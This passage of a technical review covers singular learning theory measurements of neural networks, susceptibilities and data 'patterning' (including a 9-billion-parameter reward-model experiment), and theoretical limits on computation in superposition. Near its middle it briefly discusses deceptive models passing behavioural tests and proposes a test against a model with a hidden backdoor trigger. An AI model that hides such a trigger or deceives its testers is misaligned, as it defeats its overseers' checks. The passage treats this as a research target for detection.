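In a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues judge the LLC evidence to be largely retrospective and say that nobody has yet demonstrated the prediction of a transition before it happened. That is a fair description of the work on transformers. The difficulty is partly in measurement. To forecast a switch, a researcher needs the loss and the LLC of the solution that the network will adopt next, but the estimator explores only the neighbourhood of the current one. Chen and colleagues found these values with algebra, and Carroll and colleagues by training other networks to the end, but neither approach is practical for a large model halfway through its only training run. Nobody has a way to convert Bayesian sample sizes into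 training steps, which a forecast would also need.

### When complexity falls

Real LLC curves fall as well as rise, whereas in the standard account complexity only rises. The language model's LLC fell during its third stage. Late in training, the small regression transformer's LLC fell strikingly, while many of the weights in its final layers shrank to zero and it came to compute its answer from only a few dimensions. In the gridworld, the LLC fell gradually during the last stage of every run, although the agent's behaviour barely changed.

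These falls don't contradict the free energy formula, because a lower LLC at the same loss also lowers the free energy. But the formula's two main terms don't explain why the simplification comes late. Grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later switches to a general rule, presents the same difficulty. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact LLCs for a simple class of shallow networks and treats grokking as a choice between solutions with similar training loss. The formula then favours the simpler solution by the difference in LLC times log n, where n is the number of examples. That advantage is present from early on, so the delay must come from smaller terms in the formula or from the slowness of gradient descent.

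Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem. Until such an account exists, a rise in the LLC is only modest support for the theory, because a fall would not have refuted it.

### A circuit that nobody had described

The best case that the LLC has led to a new discovery is Wang and colleagues' study of individual attention heads. They refined the LLC in two ways. One version varies only the weights of a single head, which measures how much information that head contains. The other measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code.

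The two-layer language model has sixteen heads. Heads with similar functions had LLC curves of similar shape, so automatic clustering of the curves largely matched a classification by function. Wang and colleagues also correctly predicted that induction heads would score higher on code than on general text, because code is so repetitive, and that heads specialising in phrases rare in code would score lower. One of the two induction heads scored much higher on code than the other, and when the researchers disabled each in turn, they found that the higher-scoring one mattered more for punctuation and syntax.

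The discovery concerned multigrams, which are common sequences of fragments that may have gaps between them, such as an opening bracket and its partner. A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams. Wang and colleagues suspected that more complex ones would require heads in different layers to cooperate, and that this cooperation would begin around the third stage, when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model. They investigated in three steps:

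1. They measured each head's LLC on the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which contain only the simpler patterns. From the third stage on, the first-layer multigram heads were among those that lost the most information about these patterns. This was a surprise, because disabling these heads had suggested that they worked on multigrams throughout training.
2. They proposed that the first-layer heads had stopped predicting multigrams by themselves and had begun to pass information to heads in the second layer.
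3. They disabled the first-layer heads only as inputs to a second-layer head that matches brackets. The model became worse at closing nested brackets, and the effect appeared at the point in training where they expected it. By the end of training, the same intervention had little effect on brackets that were not nested.

Wang and colleagues called the result the multigram circuit. To their knowledge, nobody had found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language before. The finding passes the discovery test because a measurement derived from the theory pointed to an unknown structure and independent interventions confirmed it. But the theory did not predict the circuit, and the network is tiny by current standards.

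A patient researcher with ordinary tools might well have found the multigram circuit. Wang and colleagues compared the refined LLC with several such tools. Disabling heads, by replacing their activations with those from another input, ranked them in almost the same order as the refined LLC did at the end of training, and such methods usually need less computing. The total curvature of the loss marked two of the stage boundaries and partly separated the types of head, although its curves were noisier than the refined LLC's. The total Fisher information of the whole model looked similar but was noisier still, partly because they gave it fewer samples than they gave the curvature. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found the circuit before, and disabling the heads had not provided the clue that started the search.

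### Models with billions of parameters

None of the stage studies described so far used a model close to the size of a commercial chatbot. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) tested LLC estimates on language models from the openly available Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The test was indirect because nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model.

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* extends this principle to singular models and proves that, for a suitable code, the extra length needed to describe the model depends on the LLC. A network with a lower LLC should therefore tolerate more compression. Experiments tested this on the Pythia models by storing their weights less precisely, replacing large matrices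 with products of smaller ones, and using other compression methods. The estimated LLC closely tracked how much compression a model could tolerate, and for some methods the relationship was linear.

Here the theory did come before the measurement, and the result is good evidence that LLC estimates carry information at this scale. It is weaker evidence for the theory itself. The estimator perturbs the weights with noise, and rounding them is also a kind of noise, so one would expect the two to agree even if Watanabe's theorems were irrelevant. Measuring compressibility also does not show whether models of this size learn in the stages that the free energy formula describes.

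Other methods can also find abrupt changes in these models. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examined 19 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, measuring how its activations change from layer to layer. Two of the measures jumped together between steps 256 and 512, very early in training, and later checkpoints showed nothing comparable. The study interprets the jump as a phase transition, but it too found the change in saved checkpoints after training had ended.

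## Can the geometry of the loss be used to read or shape a model?

The LLC can show that an attention head has become more complex, but not what the head does. A susceptibility is more specific because it relates one part of a network to one piece of data. The name comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how strongly it responds to a weak magnetic field. Here the trained network takes the place of the material, and a small change in the mix of training data that of the field.

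### Measuring a response without retraining

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of a component to a data point as

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where L is the network's average loss, ℓ is its loss on the data point, and φ is the rise in average loss when only the component's weights move away from their trained values. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. This one runs over parameter settings near the trained ones, which researchers sample with the same kind of random walk that they use to estimate the LLC.

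Suppose half of a model's predictions are repeated names, such as the second "Dursley" in a story, and the other half are new names. The random walk visits two settings of one attention head equally often.

| Setting of the head | Rise in loss, repeated names | Rise in loss, new names | Rise in average loss (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

For repeated names, ℓ − L is 0.1 at setting 1 and 0.5 at setting 2, up to a constant that doesn't affect the covariance. It rises with φ, so the covariance is 0.02 and χ is −0.02. For new names, the same calculation gives a χ of +0.02. The negative value suggests that the head helps the model predict repeated names, since changes that damage the model overall damage these predictions most. The positive value suggests that the head makes new names harder to predict.

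A researcher can also use the same numbers to estimate, without retraining, how the component would respond to new data. Adding more repeated names would make setting 2 less probable, because it predicts them badly, and the average φ would fall at a rate proportional to the covariance. This argument holds for any Bayesian model, singular or not, so a useful susceptibility is not in itself evidence for Watanabe's theorems.

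### What the measurements found in language models

Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, which Hoogland and colleagues had used to study stages of learning. They computed sixteen numbers for each text fragment, one per attention head. In each layer, a single pattern accounted for more than 95% of the variation and mainly separated the starts of words from their ends. The next pattern accounted for less than 2%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in all four training runs. Researchers already knew about this circuit, so the result is a check on the method rather than a discovery.

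*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks the same measurements through training. It plots each fragment as a point, placing fragments with similar susceptibilities close together. One axis of the resulting cloud runs from fragments that the model as a whole promotes to those it suppresses, and the cloud spreads along a second axis as the induction circuit forms. It also comes to include a previously undescribed structure, which the paper calls the "spacing fin", where spaces are ordered by how many other spaces precede them. The cloud developed similarly in different training runs.

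Wang and Murfet tested the fin by editing the training data. The fin lost its shape when they shortened every run of spaces to a single space, and a new fin appeared for brackets when they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50. The fin therefore reflects a real pattern in the data. But the plot compresses many dimensions into a picture, which can distort distances, and we can't tell from a fin which heads count the spaces or how.

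Gordon, Baker and colleagues (*Towards Spectroscopy*, 2026) used a method that doesn't depend on a picture. They measured 32 components of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, on 780,000 fragments from sources such as computer code, legal documents and emails. They linked each fragment to the 45 most similar ones and searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out, which gave 510 clusters. Many of these group fragments by function rather than spelling. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication and one that marks italics fall into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share one.

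To check the clusters, Gordon and colleagues read 30 random ones closely, and in most of these a single theme fitted more than 90% of the fragments. They also repeated the measurement with plain random noise around the trained weights, ignoring the loss. This gave 288 clusters, which were smaller and less varied and no longer separated opening quotation marks from closing ones. The shape of the loss therefore adds information, though noise alone gave more than half as many clusters.

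They also compared the clusters with the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and it doesn't rely on singular learning theory. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the fragments sampled from that cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The autoencoders belonged to a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M, and this may have affected the count. The overlap is good evidence that many clusters are real, but it doesn't show that the unmatched half are discoveries, or how many of each autoencoder's 32,768 features the clusters missed.

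The method found fewer clusters in larger models. Gordon and colleagues counted between 241 and 358 in each of five Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and most were patterns they had already seen in the smallest model. This is probably because the measurement gets worse with size, not because larger models have less structure. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier. The original 510 clusters did hold together in the larger models, unlike random groups.

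### Programs whose structure is known

Nobody knows the full structure of even a small language model, so two interpretability methods could agree and both be wrong. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying Turing machines, simple abstract computers whose complete rules fit in a table. They replaced each rule with a set of probabilities, which makes each machine a point in a continuous space. The loss is zero wherever a machine gives the right answers.

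Snikkers and colleagues experimented on 38,019 very simple machines, all of which correctly decide whether a test string contains an A or a 0. In some machines, accepted and rejected strings never pass through the same intermediate states, while in others their paths cross. The researchers proved that if the paths are separate, certain blocks of the machine's table of susceptibilities have rank at most 2, which means that two rows are enough to build all the others. Their numerical estimates agreed with the theorem. The unproved converse also held for these machines, as the low ranks appeared only where the paths were separate. A second theorem shows that if swapping certain symbols and states leaves a machine's rules unchanged, its susceptibilities have the same symmetry.

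This is the clearest evidence that susceptibilities can distinguish programs that behave identically on every test, an ability safety researchers would want. Snikkers and colleagues also constructed an example in which susceptibilities detect structure that the curvature of the loss does not, so the singular case needs more than the older tools. But these machines have only five states, none was produced by gradient descent, and the researchers knew what kind of structure to look for.

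### Running the measurement backwards

If susceptibilities predict how data change a network, they can also suggest which data would produce a wanted network. Wang and Murfet use this idea as a first step towards patterning, the most ambitious goal of developmental interpretability. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each quantity measured in the network and a column for each kind of data. Leaving out a constant, a small change in the data, dh, changes the measured quantities by dμ = χ·dh. Many changes in the data can give the same dμ, and Wang and Murfet choose the smallest,

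dh = χ⁺·dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, a version of the inverse that exists for any matrix. In the example of the two kinds of names, χ is the single row (−0.02, 0.02). To lower φ by 0.004, the formula prescribes 10 percentage points more repeated names and 10 fewer new ones, since −0.02 × 0.1 + 0.02 × (−0.1) = −0.004.

Wang and Murfet tried this on the induction circuit. They retrained the 3-million-parameter model four times at each of four settings, weighting the fragments most closely tied to the circuit 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as heavily as usual. At zero weight, induction heads hardly formed. At higher weights they formed earlier, and the models with quadruple weight often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. The prediction was right, but anyone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed that a model will not learn to continue repeated phrases if those phrases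 carry no weight in training. The measurements also took about 500 times as much computing as training the model.

In their more impressive experiment, small transformers learned to judge whether a string of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not correctly nested, such as "))((". A model could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of bracket. On the omitted strings, a model that checks the nesting scores near 1 and a model that counts scores near 0.

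Wang and Murfet compared the susceptibilities of models that had learned each rule and looked for training examples where the susceptibilities differed most. They generated more examples of these types and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Training data | Mean score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings, correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end | 0.004 |
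| More "almost equal" strings, whose two counts differ by two | 0.497 |

All 100 models that saw more almost-nested strings learned to count. The two rules give the same answer on every string in all three datasets, so the choice of examples changed which rule the models learned without indicating which one was wanted. This experiment is a better test than the one on induction because it is not obvious in advance which rule the almost-nested strings would favor.

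The other dataset worked for an unintended reason. Wang and Murfet chose the almost-equal strings to raise the LLC of the counting solution, which should make Bayesian learning avoid it. Instead, the strings lowered the LLC of both solutions, with a larger drop for nesting. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes tiny changes. The method also required trained models that had learned each solution. In this task, a developer who could tell those models apart could have added some of the omitted strings with the right labels instead. Patterning would be more useful where nobody can write or label such examples.

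### A reward model with nine billion parameters

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a model about 3,000 times larger. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to earn high scores. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The better answer is often the longer one, so reward models tend to overrate length and elaborate formatting.

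The researchers trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, which has three levels. The correct answer is more elaborate in style on the easy level, the styles match on the normal level, and the wrong answer is more elaborate on the hard level. The researchers used susceptibilities to choose weights for the training pairs that should raise the loss on the easy level and lower it on the hard level, then retrained the model with those weights. A finer version set separate loss targets for five subject areas.

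| Accuracy (%) | Original | Simple target | Finer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

As a side effect, the simple target lowered accuracy at the easy level by 44 points on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Every training pair has its own weight, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the weights. Patterning had cut the average weight to 0.27 for 2,112 pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. Resetting these weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13 points and left the improvement on the hard level intact. Diagnosing side effects this way may turn out to be as useful as the improvement itself.

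Patterning has a mixed record against baselines. Weighting pairs by length alone did far worse, overshooting so much that the model became more accurate on the hard level than on the easy one. SteerRM, a method by Sun and colleagues that suppresses formatting features found by sparse autoencoders, did about as well as patterning. Its best gain on the hard level was 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 in a version that also drew on RM-Bench. Patterning gained 14.2, though the methods were tested on different reward models. SteerRM needs no training, whereas patterning required about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to compute the susceptibilities, followed by retraining. More and better data can improve accuracy much more than either method. Wang and colleagues cite a reward model of similar size, trained on tens of millions of pairs, that scores 93.5% on the hard level.

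The computation needed to find the weights matters less if they can be reused for other models. The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model raised hard-level accuracy by 16.0 points in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion. In a Llama model, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points.

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither was a fully independent test. The changes to the data were also far too large for the linear formula. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights under the simple target, and the researchers swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs. They say the success of such large changes is an empirical finding that does not follow from the theory.

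### What it would take to shape a frontier model

A developer would need a target before using patterning on a frontier model. A target for style was fairly easy to define, because a benchmark can change the style of an answer and keep its content. Wang and Murfet suggest that a future target might require that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data, but nobody can yet specify those patterns. A behavioural test is a poor substitute because a deceptive model might pass it.

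The measurements would also have to stay accurate in much larger models, and the falling number of clusters in the Pythia models is a bad sign. Computing weights on a small model and reusing them on a large one avoids the problem only for structures that both models share. A dangerous ability that appears only at the larger size would have no susceptibilities to measure in the smaller one. Wang and Murfet have also changed the data only once, before training, but frontier models go through several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model's own behaviour produces much of the data.

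The reward-model experiment did not go on to train a chatbot on the corrected scores, which is the step users would notice. A convincing demonstration would include that step and target something more serious than style. For example, one team could train a model with a hidden trigger like the one in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, and a second team could use susceptibilities to reweight the data and retrain the model. Independent testers would then look for the trigger using inputs the second team had never seen, and compare the result with that of ordinary data filtering given the same computing budget.

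## How much can a network compute when its features overlap?

The local learning coefficient measures how complex a trained network is, but not how the features inside it share neurons. Researchers who study computation in superposition ask how many features a layer of a given width can hold, and how many new ones it can compute from them. A layer can hold far more features than it can use in computation.

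### Storage is cheap

A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are typically within about two degrees of perpendicular, so their overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) is about 0.03. Even among a million random directions, the largest overlap between any two is about 0.24.

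A network stores a set of active features by adding up their directions. It reads one feature by multiplying the sum by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products. An active feature scores 1, plus or minus its overlaps with the other active features, while an inactive feature scores only its overlaps with the active ones. If two of the million features are active, each of them scores at least 0.76 and no inactive feature scores above 0.48, so a cut-off of 0.5 identifies exactly which features are active.

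The largest overlap among m random directions in d dimensions is roughly 2√(ln m/d). Keeping it below a fixed tolerance requires d to grow only in proportion to log m, so going from a thousand features to a million doubles the dimensions needed. This works only if few features are active at once. With a thousand active, the overlaps would typically add up to about 1, as large as the signal.

### Computing every pair

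A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. For example, it might combine "this text is in French" with "this text is about cooking" to detect French recipes. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied the simplest version of this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). Their network receives m features, each on or off, with at most a small number s on at once. It must compute the logical AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise.

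A single neuron can compute one AND by adding two inputs, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. Hänni and Mendel's team makes the pairs share neurons instead:

1. Connect each neuron to a small random selection of the inputs, with weight 1.
2. Subtract 1 from each neuron's total and replace negative results with zero. A neuron now stays at zero unless at least two of its inputs are on.
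3. To read the AND of a pair, average the neurons that connect to both of its features.

Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons and each connects to any given input feature with probability 0.05. Every pair of features then shares about 25 neurons. If only features A, B and C are on, the average readings are as follows.

| Pair | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both on) | 1 | 1.05 |
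| A and D (only A on) | 0 | 0.10 |
| D and E (both off) | 0 | 0.007 |

A neuron that connects to A and D gives a false signal only if it also connects to B or C, and only one in twenty connects to each. The connections have to be sparse to keep these false signals rare. If the connection probability were 0.5, the reading for A and D would average 1.0, the same as a true AND. But at 0.005, most pairs would have no neuron in common, and the network could not compute their ANDs. Hänni and colleagues prove that with a suitable probability in between, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m.

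That result assumes that each input has its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, every neuron must read its features from overlapping directions, and each reading has an error of about 1/√d, where d is the number of neurons. Ignoring logarithms, a neuron connects to about m/√d features. Their errors have random signs and add up to about √m/d^0.75, which stays small only if d is larger than m^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives this count as Õ(m^(2/3)), where the tilde means that powers of log m are left out. For 1,000 features, it gives 100 neurons.

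The paper is not consistent about this number. One of its theorems gives √m instead, but the noise calculation for sparse wiring supports m^(2/3). A corollary that allows m to be any fixed power of d belongs to a separate result about layers whose weights are all random. Hänni and colleagues prove that such a layer, if wide enough, represents every AND before any training. Adding up the outputs of the neurons whose weights for two features have the same sign, and subtracting the others, reads out the AND of those features. A linear probe can therefore detect a combination of concepts that the network never uses, so a successful probe is weak evidence about what the network is doing.

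### Stopping errors from building up

Most useful computations take several steps. If one layer outputs 0.1 where it should output 0, and the next layer adds up many such errors, the signal is soon lost. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. This layer copies each feature, with random signs, to a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, then rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number. A few ordinary neurons can together do the rounding by computing a staircase function that is flat near each whole number, which removes any error below one third.

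Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and one feature is on. Each feature goes to 100 neurons, and each reading has an error of about 0.01. With 20,000 features, a neuron collects 200 of these errors, which add up to about 0.14, and rounding nearly always removes them. With a million features, it collects 10,000 errors, which add up to about 1, and rounding gives the wrong answer. A million is 10,000 to the power 1.5, and in general the method works for up to Õ(d^1.5) features in a layer of d neurons.

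A network of width d that alternates the two kinds of layer can emulate a logic circuit with Õ(d^1.5) gates in each layer, if few gates are on at once. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit and fails on a negligible fraction of inputs. Each layer computes only about m chosen pairs, because computing every pair at every step would make the number of features grow too quickly.

### A limit that no design can beat

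In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds for this kind of computation. In their task, the network must compute the AND of each pair in an ordered list of m′ pairs drawn from m features. One network design must handle every possible list, with only its parameters changing.

The proof works by counting the possible lists. Each list requires different parameter values, because networks with the same parameters compute the same function. With 1,000 features and 1,000 outputs, there are 499,500 possible pairs for the first place on the list, 499,499 for the second, and so on. Giving each list its own parameter values takes about 1,000 × log₂ 499,500, or 18,900 bits. In general, the parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each parameter stores a fixed number of bits, the network also needs on the order of m′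 log m′ parameters. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, so n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′).

This argument does not depend on the activation function, the wiring or how the weights were found. Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that are wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs by counting only lists that differ from one another on many inputs. The bound applies to almost all lists, but a list with a simple pattern might need a much shorter description.

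The bound implies that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many. Hänni and colleagues similarly expect the number of usable features to grow with the square of the width, and suggest that sparse autoencoders should have dictionaries of about that size.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches the limit, with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. They give each output its own random set of neurons and connect both of its inputs to that set. In the all-pairs design, each input has its own set, and a pair relies on the neurons that its two inputs' sets share. Separate sets for outputs work best when each input appears in few pairs, so Adler and Shavit use different wiring for inputs that appear in more than m′^(1/4) pairs. Thresholds then remove the remaining noise, which makes the answers exact and allows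 any number of these computations to be chained.

### Are the two neuron counts consistent?

Ignoring constants, Hänni and colleagues' formula gives 100 neurons for 1,000 features and all 499,500 pairs of them, while Adler and Shavit's lower bound for 499,500 outputs is about 3,100 neurons. The two results appear to contradict each other.

Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier method by three members of Hänni's team beats their bound. They point out that the method's inputs and outputs were not in superposition, but this can't fully explain the result, because they also say that their bound holds whether or not they are. The more important difference is in what counts as part of the network.

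When the task includes every pair, only the order of the outputs is left to specify, which takes about 8.7 million bits. Adler and Shavit's network has to deliver each output to its assigned place by itself. Hänni and colleagues' network leaves its outputs unordered, as overlapping patterns in 100 neurons, and the user must supply the right vector to read a particular AND. There are 499,500 such vectors with 100 entries each, or about 50 million numbers, which aren't included in the neuron count. The two results don't contradict each other once these numbers are counted as parameters.

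A fairer comparison has both networks compute about m chosen pairs from m features and pass the answers on in superposition. The table again omits constants, and its last column also omits unspecified powers of log m.

| Features and outputs | Lower bound | Adler and Shavit's network | Hänni and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 315 | 100 |
| 1 million | 4,500 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
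| 1 billion | 173,000 | 945,000 | 1,000,000 |

The counts are consistent here, because m^(2/3) eventually grows faster than √(m log m). Adler and Shavit's design is better in the limit, but the formulas do not show that it is better at the size of any real network.

### Why one design stops at d^1.5

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) attributes the gap between Hänni and colleagues' d^1.5 features and Adler and Shavit's nearly d² to how each design reads its features. In a table of how strongly each of F features affects each feature's reading, perfect readings would put 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. That perfect table would have rank F, but all the readings pass through d neurons, so the actual table has rank at most d. The average squared error must therefore be at least (F − d)/(d(F − 1)), which is close to 1/d when F is much larger than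 d.

The typical error of a linear reading is at least about 1/√d, whatever directions are chosen. Hänni and colleagues' error-correction layer tolerates incoming errors up to about d^0.25/√m. These two limits are equal when m = d^1.5.

A threshold only has to separate on from off, so its output can be exactly right even when the readings contain errors. Borobia and colleagues prove that with d² features in random directions, a threshold recovers the active features with high probability if the number active is below a limit of order d/log d. Adler and Shavit apply thresholds after every stage and can therefore approach d² features.

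Both designs round, but they tolerate different amounts of error before rounding. Hänni and colleagues require every linear reading to be accurate to about 1/√d, so they spread each feature over about √d neurons to keep interference between features that share a neuron small. Adler and Shavit accept interference as large as 1/log m, so they need only about log m neurons per feature. Each neuron then serves fewer features and collects less noise. This explains the difference between the two designs, but it doesn't prove that every design with accurate linear readings is limited to d^1.5.

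### Whole networks inside a larger one

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logic gates on pairs of on/off features to small neural networks that perform arbitrary tasks. They argued that one large network can contain T small ones with n parameters each, provided that only k of them are active on any input and the large network has about k·T·n parameters. Capacity then depends on the number of weights, not the number of neurons. Some of their mathematics was wrong, because the large network's errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects the design and keeps the main conclusion.

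In the corrected version, several neurons of the large network hold copies of each neuron of a small one, and averaging the copies recovers its value. Any two small networks share at most one of these copies for each of their neurons. An active network therefore leaks a little of its signal into many inactive ones. The inactive networks' weights still act on the leaked signal and return it as noise in the next layer. If a large network of width D contains T small ones of width d, this noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. That factor is greater than 1 whenever the small networks have more neurons in total than the large one, the only case where superposition saves neurons.

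The solution is to make each small network ignore small disturbances while it is inactive. Its neurons stay at zero, and noise can travel only through neurons that an active network is using. With z small networks active at once, the large network can then hold up to

T ≈ D²/(z²d²),

leaving out logarithms. For example, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer might hold 10,000 small networks of width 10 with ten active at a time, compared with 1,000 if none of them shared neurons.

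The worst noise appears only from the second layer on, so an experiment with a single computing layer misses the main difficulty. *Circuits in Superposition 2* also makes the tentative, testable prediction that each circuit in a real network uses only a small fraction of the neurons.

The constants may be unfavourable. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected design with hand-written weights that make one network perform many rotations of two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment on the paper, the design works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, which allows little superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. At that limit, sharing neurons reduces the total number needed only if the large network is more than 250 times as wide as each small one.

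### Sparse, Boolean and built by hand

All these designs require that few features or small networks be active at once, but extra activity affects some more than others. The width of Hänni and colleagues' network grows with s², where s is the number of active features. The width of Adler and Shavit's grows by a factor of about v·2^v·log m for v active features. With ten active features, that factor is more than 10,000. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

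The logic-gate designs also rely on features being Boolean (either on or off), which makes rounding safe. A feature such as the brightness of a picture or the warmth of a review can take any value, so rounding it to 0 or 1 would destroy information. *Circuits in Superposition 2* lets the small networks have continuous activations, but has to assume that these networks tolerate noise.

Finally, mathematicians chose the weights in these networks, and gradient descent might never find them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that such designs generally rely on sparse weights, whereas a trained network may have dense ones. According to a comment on *Ping pong computation in superposition*, the construction there has no noise and rests on a different principle. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks use any of these methods. This doubt applies less to Adler and Shavit's counting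 argument, because its limit holds for any weights, including those that training finds.

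## Do trained networks use these constructions, and has anyone built on them?

Hänni and colleagues argue that real networks may well use their design, because wide networks with random weights already represent every AND. Researchers can check this by training a network with fewer neurons than it has functions to compute and examining the weights that gradient descent finds. The best-known network trained this way seemed to be evidence for such a design, but turned out not to be.

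### A network that seemed to share its neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons on 100 inputs, most of them zero at a time. For each input x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A direct connection carried the inputs to the output, so the neurons only had to supply the 100 ReLUs. A network that assigns one ReLU to each neuron can compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than such a network would, so it seemed to be sharing its neurons among all 100. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should.

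Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found another explanation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a paper that dates from a 2025 workshop. The direct connection stored the 100 inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so each input leaked into the other inputs' outputs. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting these leaks. In effect, the neurons' target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where x is now the list of all inputs and M is a matrix that describes the leaks.

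The deciding test was to set M to zero. The network then did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 functions and ignores the other 50. The leaks might still have helped only during training, by steering the network towards a shared solution that would work without them. To check this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with the leaks and continued training it without them. Its loss went straight back to that of the 50-function solution. Stronger leaks also gave a larger advantage, up to a limit. Together, these results are convincing evidence that the low loss did not come from superposition. Nobody has fully explained how the trained network works, though. Weights derived from M alone beat the 50-function solution but did not match the trained network.

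### The choice of loss matters

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both papers, then helped to find a version that probably does compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct connection and trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of its errors instead of the average square. Suppose one network makes errors of 0.6 and 0 on two functions, and another makes an error of 0.45 on each. The first has the lower sum of squares (0.36 against 0.405), but the second has the lower sum of fourth powers (0.082 against 0.130), so training on fourth powers favours the network with even errors.

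With squared error, their network learned 50 of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, with a loss about 28 times lower than that of the 50-function solution. The other exponents above 2 they tried, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

The trained weights look much like Hänni and colleagues' sparse random wiring. Each input connects strongly to five to seven neurons, and each neuron connects strongly to ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second input every time. They also built a network by hand from their own wiring pattern and three numbers: a weight for connected neurons, a weight for unconnected ones, and a scale for the output. Its loss was only 12% higher than the trained network's.

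Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the match with the theory suggestive rather than exact. Their network applies a function to each continuous input separately, whereas Hänni and colleagues' network combines on/off inputs in pairs. Their network also has only one layer of neurons, so it cannot show whether training would produce anything like the error-correction layers. *Compressed Computation* trained networks on the pairwise ANDs, and they learned dense wiring. But it kept the inputs and outputs out of superposition and limited only the number of neurons, so its networks do not approach the theoretical limits on parameters.

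Borobia and colleagues confirmed that the loss matters, using 400 small networks of up to 400 neurons. They calculated how many features can be active at once before a linear reading of some feature can fail. For networks trained on squared error, the limit was one. For networks trained on the fourth power of the error, it rose with width, from 4.5 to 10.5. Before training the widest networks, they fitted a formula to the three narrower widths and recorded its prediction of 10.79 for the widest. The result was 10.51, which supports the formula, though only on the same kind of task.

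Language models minimise a third loss, which depends on the probability they give to the correct text fragment. It is unclear whether this loss favours shared or dedicated neurons.

### Real dictionaries are less even than random ones

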